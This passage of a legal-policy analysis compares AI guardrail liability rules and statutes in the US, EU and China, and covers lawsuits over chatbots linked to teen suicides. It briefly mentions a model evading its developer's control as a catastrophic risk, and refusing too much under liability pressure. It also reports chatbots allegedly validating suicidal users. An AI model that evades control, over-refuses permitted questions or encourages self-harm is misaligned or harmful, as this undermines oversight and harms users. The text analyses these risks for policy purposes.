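*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful about how liability and openness interact. It draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. But regulators in most of these industries already require records, so the comparison is a stronger argument for mandatory documentation than for leaving the choice to developers. Records help a company that found a danger and dealt with it but hurt one that found the danger and launched anyway, and a developer cannot know before testing which it will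 be.

### The case for relying mainly on liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in Lawfare that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability corrects this directly. Lawmakers must agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write a rule, but liability does not require this agreement because damages depend on the harm that occurs. Rules also tend to enforce established practices, while a company that must pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to invent better ones. Porcaro (2026) similarly argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that strict liability would push developers to improve guardrails, which are bound to remain imperfect.

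The worked example reveals a weakness in this argument. Suppose 80% of stopped offenders succeed elsewhere, and the developer is strictly liable for every incident involving its own model. The guardrail would save the developer $100 million in damages but prevent only $20 million of harm, because four of the five incidents would still happen elsewhere, where the developer isn't liable. A court could correct for this by excusing the developer whenever an offender would have succeeded anyway, but it would seldom know when that was the case.

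Strict liability also gives a developer little reason to avoid false refusals, except when they drive customers away. Ramakrishnan considers a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil would use subsidies to reward the benefits of AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised company would save money by refusing to answer the dosage questions.

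Weil proposes charging developers for near misses when the possible harm is too large for any company to pay for. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial tricks or pressures 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore give each victim an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

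That is 200 times the compensation. Weil accepts that courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, so the law would have to change. He also concedes that the method works badly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a near miss first. The method could make developers even more reluctant to investigate risks, since a company that had estimated the 0.2% risk itself would have supplied the figure that most increased its damages.

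Weil also proposes that legislatures require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would examine the guardrails before launch, and a developer could release the model only if it had obtained cover or set aside enough money of its own. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect tort law to remain useful after regulation arrives, so they and Weil disagree less than it first appears.

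### Rules that go out of date or favour large firms

Weil's criticism of rules is strongest where technology changes quickly, because an agency that knows less than the developers has to write the rules and keep revising them. If a law in early 2025 had required separate filters on requests and answers, it would have locked in a design that Anthropic has since improved on using a fraction of the computing power.

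Courts and state legislatures may not do better. Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they lack the tools to make liability consistent and fair. Weil answers that strict liability would not set a list of precautions that could vary by state. That answer does not apply to negligence, because juries in two states could judge the same guardrail differently.

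Rules can also favour large firms, because an outside audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Liability can have the same effect. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* warns that broad liability for misuse could limit AI development to the richest companies and make the others restrict their features and users. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so it has an interest in lighter liability, but a small company is less likely to survive a large judgment.

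Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting less capable models. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on developers based on computing power and assessments of their models' capability. Exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as useful to an attacker when its developer is small.

### A named guardrail, a measured result or a documented process

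The simplest mandate specifies a particular guardrail, such as a crisis-line message for anyone who mentions suicide. An inspector can check compliance in minutes, and a small developer knows exactly what to build. But a developer can comply without protecting many people. ChatGPT Health had a crisis banner, but it failed to appear for most of the suicidal patients in Ramaswamy and colleagues' audit. Specifying the guardrail works best for simple measures that are unlikely to change, such as keeping certain safety records for a fixed period.

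A law could instead require a measured result, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, and let developers choose how to achieve it. They could then adopt better methods without waiting for the law to change. But a trustworthy test is hard to find. Even Anthropic's large red-teaming effort produced too few jailbreaks to show that its newest weapons filter was harder to beat than the previous version. Developers may also train their models to pass a known test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the questions. The law would need a limit on false refusals too, because a model that refused everything would pass any test of harmful answers.

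Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider using other developers' behaviour as the standard. A developer found liable for a catastrophe could owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and the omission was plausibly a cause. Developers would have to follow their rivals' improvements without an official naming each one. But the rule would do little if every company omitted the same guardrail, and a court would have to decide which companies were comparable.

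If nobody yet knows which guardrail works, a law can require a documented process. The developer would have to identify foreseeable misuses, test how much easier the model makes them, explain its choice of guardrails, and record what happened after launch. This fits Ramakrishnan's concern well, because a developer that must test can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. But a company can complete all the paperwork and still release a dangerous model, so an independent reviewer must be able to reject a poor explanation.

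*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving this work to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers who chose to be certified would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Fathom, an advocacy group where Ball was a fellow, also links the duty of care to independent verification organisations. Ball's proposal would make it less risky for developers to look for dangers, but some victims would lose their claims, and certified developers would have less reason to do more than the certificate required. If developers also chose and paid their certifiers, strict certifiers could lose business to lenient ones, and the government would have to inspect certifiers' work closely enough to identify the lenient ones.

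## What existing laws require of developers

Legislatures have already tried all three designs. California requires a crisis protocol for companion chatbots, the European Union and China require developers to reduce risk, and California and New York make the largest developers publish a safety process and follow it.

| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Status on 6 December 2026 |
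|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone whom a violation injures | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
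| China's Interim Measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | In force since August 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
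| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's Attorney General | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

### A crisis protocol for companion chatbots

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or technical help. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could cover ChatGPT even if OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion. Many people who start using a chatbot for help with schoolwork go on to use it for companionship.

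The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. A developer with its own app is an operator. If a deployer builds a companion chatbot on someone else's hosted model, the deployer has to comply, and the model's developer has no separate duty under the statute.

An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

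The word "knows" weakens the protection for children, because a company that doesn't estimate its users' ages will know of fewer minors and owe these extra duties to fewer of them. If it does estimate ages, it may have to argue in court over whether an estimate counts as knowledge.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, like a count of banned accounts, and it won't show whether anyone called the helpline.

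### Reducing risk in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly those capable enough to cause large-scale damage across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others based on their capabilities. A developer based outside the EU must comply if it offers such a model in the EU.

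The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its guardrails. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers from intruders. The duty to mitigate comes closest to a general mandate for guardrails, because a developer that finds a systemic risk must act on it. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain.

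The Code of Practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer sets an acceptable level in advance, with a safety margin, and tests the model against it. The developer should go ahead only if the result is acceptable. The chapter suggests guardrails such as filters on requests and answers, trained refusals, and giving vetted users access first. These guardrails must withstand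 jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model.

The developer therefore sets its own limit, but the Commission can dispute it. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to add guardrails or to restrict or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is an effective remedy for a hosted model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

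### Test scores in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services forbid providers to generate content that Chinese law prohibits. A provider that discovers such content must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The Measures also deal more directly with individual offenders than any other law in the table. A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the user.

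A technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for refusals. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Western legislatures have mostly not set limits on false refusals.

The scores are still a weak guarantee against persistent attackers. The prohibited content also includes political speech, because the Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A filter that satisfies the regulator may therefore block a historian's research questions as well as requests for help with poisoning someone. A legislature elsewhere could adopt the two percentages without the list of prohibited subjects.

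### A published process in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes both the original training run and later retraining. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

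A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what guardrails it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles incidents. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

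The duty to follow the framework makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding. If a developer's framework commits it to two separate filters on questions about viruses and it switches one off to save money, it has broken the law even if nobody misuses the model. It could instead rewrite the framework to require only one filter, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no minimum standard of safety, so a cautious company may take on stricter legal duties than a careless one.

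It also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the full versions for five years. Employees who assess these risks can report serious dangers to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. This only partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid looking for dangers, because employees can't report dangers that nobody has noticed.

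All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

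The last phrase excludes much intentional misuse. The definition can apply when an agent breaks into a power grid with nobody directing it, but it probably does not apply when a criminal closely supervises the same attack, even though the damage is identical and this kind of misuse is more familiar. The EU's Code covers cyberattacks whether or not a person is directing the model.

The statute handles uplift more neatly by not counting a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a library book as an alternative source but not a rival's chatbot, so developers of equally capable models cannot use one another as an excuse. A developer also cannot cite an open-weight model, even one that thousands of people have downloaded, which makes the exclusion somewhat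 stricter than a test that only compared the harm with and without the developer's model.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. If a user gets past a model's filters and obtains instructions for making a pathogen, but the police arrest him before he can use them, the developer apparently doesn't have to report it, although other developers could learn a lot from the case. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so victims can't use that law to get them.

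California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is modest for large frontier developers. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million, which equals the maximum penalty for 300 violations in California. Smaller frontier developers in California must also publish basic information, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the state's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

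### New York's narrower second version

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator could have sued over that risk without having to show that the developer had broken its own rules.

In October 2025, before the bill was signed, MultiState (2025) wrote that Governor Kathy Hochul might request amendments to bring it closer to California's law. She signed it that December, subject to amendments that replaced the prohibition with a duty, much like SB 53's, to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

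This change made compliance easier for developers, which can use much the same documents in both states. It also removed the only rule in either state that would have barred a large developer from releasing a model because it was too dangerous. The rule's "unreasonable risk" standard was workable, though vaguely worded, because courts apply the same idea in every negligence case.

### Consumer-protection law as an indirect mandate

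American consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, though they don't mention jailbreaks or crisis banners. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers must therefore add the guardrails needed to make that claim true or change the advertisement.

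A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. Under the federal test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the Hand formula and could apply to a developer that had made no promises about safety. State attorneys general can usually seek penalties for a false claim without proving that it caused any particular death, but a bereaved family suing for damages would have to prove that link.

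Kentucky was the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that weak guardrails had exposed minors to harm. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC, Florida wants a court to enforce the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and limit the collection of children's data. The state also seeks rulings that OpenAI breached a duty of care and that its sale and marketing of ChatGPT are a public nuisance.

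Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They point to the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and to its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also cite whistleblowers' warnings as a sign that the company should have known of the dangers. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

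In these suits, the states are asking judges to do some of a regulator's work. They seek civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A court is better placed to decide whether an advertisement was false than to decide when a self-improving model is safe enough to build.

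OpenAI replies that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack. In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it concedes that "no system can be perfect" and lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) adds that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that, according to OpenAI, outside experts review the company's policies and ChatGPT's behaviour.

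OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and AsiaOne notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. If that version is safer, a judge would have good reason not to order further changes, but it would not make earlier claims of safety true. The states doubt that the new version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections do not work as intended.

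The allegations remain unproven, and none of the nine cases against OpenAI had reached trial by 6 December 2026. Similar suits have led companies to change products without a final judgment. In August, Meta settled claims from nearly every state over social media addiction among teenagers and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bind only Meta, which supports OpenAI's argument that lawsuits are a poor way to write rules for an industry. Nine courts could also reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

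A deception claim depends on what the developer said, so companies have an incentive to reduce their exposure by promising less and adding many warnings, which don't protect a teenager who never reads them. An unfairness claim avoids that problem, but the state must then prove that the injury outweighed the benefits, which requires evidence about guardrails that is still scarce.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

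Congress can override state law by statute, which is called pre-emption, but it has not done so for AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

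Lawsuits can help weaken a law before any court rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, while the matter was still undecided, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original Act once.

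The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, it would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in those areas. That description closely fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it fits SB 243 and the suits against OpenAI much less well because the bill would preserve protections for minors and laws that apply to businesses generally.

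Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed a different approach in November. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. This would require deciding which rules are stricter, which is not always obvious. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15-day one, but a strict jailbreak test and a strict limit on false refusals are hard to compare because they protect different people.

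*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Developers have to comply with the state laws already in force until Congress acts or a court rules.

### The White House Accord

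The federal government has meanwhile relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

The original text had no dates. After a meeting with the government's AI task force in December, each company agreed to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,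 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Each signatory writes its own minimum standards, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and meet every commitment due by then without changing its guardrails. The deadlines are still useful because outsiders can check whether a company has met them, and an auditor who finds a serious weakness creates a record that the company will struggle to explain away.

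The choice of auditor will matter a great deal, and two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 partly address it. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The Accord's signatories could choose auditors from that register, though the Accord does not require it.

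A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable indirectly. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its guardrails, a state can sue it for deception. The statement may also violate SB 53 if it concerns catastrophic risk. However, a company that openly breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Accord.

### A suicidal teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old in California tells a hosted chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die. The chatbot keeps talking to him, shows no crisis message, and eventually agrees that nobody would miss him.

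If the chatbot counts as a companion, SB 243 is the most useful of these laws. The missing referral looks like a violation, and the reply about nobody missing him is the kind of content the protocol is supposed to prevent. The operator would argue that it had a protocol, which failed on this occasion. A court would have to decide whether maintaining a protocol means having one or having one that works. If having one were enough, the duty would be nearly worthless, given how often ChatGPT Health's banner failed to appear in Ramaswamy and colleagues' audit. Even if the protocol has to work, his family would have to show that the violation caused an injury.

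The law does not forbid the chatbot from continuing the conversation after showing the message. This is sensible, because cutting off a lonely teenager could make things worse, but the law also doesn't require the operator to switch the user to a safer model, alert a parent or bring in a human. A December 2025 draft on humanlike chatbots from China's internet regulator was stricter. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

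A state could also sue for deception if the developer had told parents that the chatbot was safe for teenagers. SB 53 does not apply here because one death is far below its threshold of 50 and it does not list encouraging suicide among the conduct it covers. In Europe, Article 5 of the AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. This ban might apply to a companion chatbot that made a teenager dependent on it. A developer would answer that failing to notice his distress does not amount to exploiting his age.

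Most of these rules don't cover the hardest version of the case, in which the boy never says he wants to die and asks only how tall certain buildings are. SB 243's referral duty may never apply, because he has not expressed a suicidal thought. None of these laws specifies how hard a developer must look for danger that appears only when someone reads several conversations together.

### Help with a biological weapon

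Suppose a large developer finds before release that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Under SB 53, it must assess the risk as its framework describes, apply the guardrails the framework calls for, publish a summary and avoid misleading anyone about the danger. It may then release the model if the framework permits. SB 53 punishes a developer for hiding the danger or breaking its own rules, but not for making those rules too lax. The RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January.

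EU law goes further by requiring the developer to mitigate the risk whatever its own framework says, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that released the model with no filter on biology questions would almost certainly be in breach. It might not be if it had a good filter that an expert took seven hours to beat. As of December 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, so developers do not yet know how much remaining risk it will tolerate.

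A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations falls entirely outside SB 53, even if it is better at biology than a larger one. California's legislature anticipated this gap and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027. The gap is smaller in the EU because the Commission can designate a smaller model based on its capabilities.

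### Fraud and wrong medical advice

The American statutes leave out most of the misuse that ordinary people are likely to encounter. If a criminal uses a hosted writing assistant to send fraudulent messages to thousands of pensioners, the harm doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, and the rules for companion chatbots don't cover a writing assistant. The EU's duties concern risks on a much larger scale. Of the laws in the table, only China's clearly requires the developer to act against the criminal once it discovers the fraud. Consumer-protection law might help if the developer had made false claims about its fraud controls, but the pensioners never read those claims and weren't its customers.

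The woman who asks whether to take a blood thinner is hardly better protected. A state could sue if the developer had falsely promised medical accuracy. But if the developer described its chatbot honestly and the answer was wrong, none of the California or New York AI statutes described here would have required it to warn her or refer her to a doctor. Her best chance of compensation would be an ordinary lawsuit for negligence or a defective product.

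## Judging a missing guardrail: negligence and defective design

In a negligence claim over a missing guardrail, the jury judges the developer's conduct and decides whether it took reasonable care in designing, testing and running the model. In a design-defect claim, the jury judges the model itself and decides whether its design was unreasonably dangerous. Lawyers usually plead both because different evidence supports each claim. If engineers asked for a crisis filter and managers refused to pay for it, the refusal helps prove negligence. If the finished chatbot gives suicidal teenagers advice about methods, its answers help prove a defect even if nobody at the company discussed the subject.

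### Two tests for a defective design

A design defect affects every copy of a product, unlike a manufacturing defect such as a crack in one bottle. A missing guardrail is normally a matter of design, because everyone who uses a hosted model gets the same weights and filters. American courts have two main tests for a design defect.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) traces this test to the version of the Restatement adopted in 1965, when most cases concerned manufacturing defects. An ordinary consumer can recognize a defect of that kind, such as a soft-drink bottle that explodes, without an expert's help.

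Some conversations with chatbots are nearly as easy to judge. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, who indicated to ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. The chatbot replied with a farewell that included the words "you did good", which few people would expect from a product they also use for everyday tasks.

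The test works less well for fraud and hacking. Ordinary consumers don't know what share of requests for exploits a filter should catch, and a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email has no expectations of a writing assistant she never used. A developer could also argue that ordinary users expect some bad medical advice, because everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. On that reasoning, the test would protect people less as a danger became better known.

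Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. The Restatement's 1998 volume on products liability also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product useful. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding version, though most use some form of risk-utility test for designs. For the woman who asked about a blood thinner, an alternative might be a model that prompts her for information about falls and kidney disease before it answers. A model that blocked every question about medicines would not qualify, because it would remove the benefit along with the risk.

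This comparison resembles the Hand formula, so "strict" liability for a design works much like negligence. The main difference is that the jury judges the finished design and need not decide who at the company made a careless choice.

Identifying an alternative design is hard when the fault lies in the model's training. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. A plaintiff therefore cannot point to a faulty line of code. Filters, age checks and crisis messages are easier to challenge because engineers write them deliberately and can switch them on and off. An expert could run the same conversation with and without a filter and compare the answers, if the developer still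 has the old model.

States also differ on who must prove what. Florida's supreme court endorsed the consumer-expectations test in 2015. California allows either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs there show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The reply to Shamblin probably meets that condition, but it is less clear whether jurors could judge from experience how a model should handle months of ambiguous conversation.

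### Whether a hosted model is a product

These tests apply only to products. Someone injured by a service, such as a doctor's treatment, generally has to prove negligence. Sharkey explains that courts made this distinction partly to avoid imposing strict liability on professionals, who exercise judgment for each client.

A hosted model has features of both a service and a product. The user never receives an object, since the weights stay on the developer's servers, and each answer is written for one person, as an accountant's advice would be. But no human exercises judgment over the answer, and the developer supplies the same system to everyone, as a manufacturer does.

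In California, two rules that help plaintiffs apply to products but not to services. The first is the *Barker* rule on who must prove a design's benefits. The second concerns safety measures introduced after an injury. Plaintiffs normally can't use these measures to prove that the company had been careless, but the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction does not cover strict products liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. If ChatGPT is a product, their lawyers have a better chance of using those controls to prove that the earlier design was defective. If it is a service, they could use the controls only for narrower purposes, such as showing that the measure was feasible.

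Classification also matters when a deployer builds an app on someone else's model. Sharkey quotes the Supreme Court of California's view that component suppliers are part of the enterprise that produces and sells the finished product. A developer could therefore be strictly liable for a defective model inside another company's app, even if the injured person had never heard of the developer.

Lawsuits against social media companies raised the same question earlier, and judges disagreed. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". A federal judge in the same state considered each disputed function separately instead of classifying whole platforms, as National Law Review recounts. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge rejected the products liability claims but let a negligence claim continue,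 so a family whose products liability claims fail can still have a case.

Courts can assess many guardrails by considering each function separately. For example, a court can treat an age check or a parental control as part of a product without deciding whether a chatbot's sentences are too. This approach is harder to apply to trained refusal, because the same weights produce both the refusals and the answers. If a model fails to decline a question about suicide methods, giving the harmful answer is itself the failure to refuse.

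Sharkey argues that courts should give up the traditional distinction and treat AI as a product because it exposes society to grave and widespread harm, just as earlier judges extended liability when cars and mass-produced goods brought new dangers. The largest chatbots would then count as products, but scale is an odd basis for the definition. A therapy chatbot with 200 patients could harm each of them as much as ChatGPT could, and a bank's payment service can cause enormous losses, yet no one calls it a product. A better reason to treat AI as a product is that the developer chooses one design for all its users and can test it before anyone uses it.

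### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important American ruling on the question concerned Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using it in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. According to a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the program presented itself as a real person and as a lover, and his mental health soon declined severely. He killed himself in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

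Garcia's objections included the lack of age checks, a filter for obscene material, and a monthly fee, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. These choices suited her argument because the company could have changed them without giving its characters any particular opinions.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company also argued that software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected these arguments and ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

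The strict liability, negligence and wrongful death claims could therefore proceed. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume the alleged facts are true. Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether an age check would have saved Setzer, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also left the boundary between the app and its expressions vague. Almost any harmful answer could count as the result of a defect if the test is whether a better design would have prevented it, but very little would count if every sentence the chatbot writes is an expression.

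Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads the decision as extending the approach of the social media cases to chatbots. That seems right, but a federal trial judge's ruling on Florida law does not bind courts in California. Conway also refused permission for an early appeal, which might have produced a more authoritative ruling.

The case then settled before a jury heard the evidence about the missing guardrails. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the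 case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the matter. That period ended in April.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at the age of 16. In their complaint, as summarised by their law firm, Edelson (2026), his parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim negligence and strict products liability, among other things.

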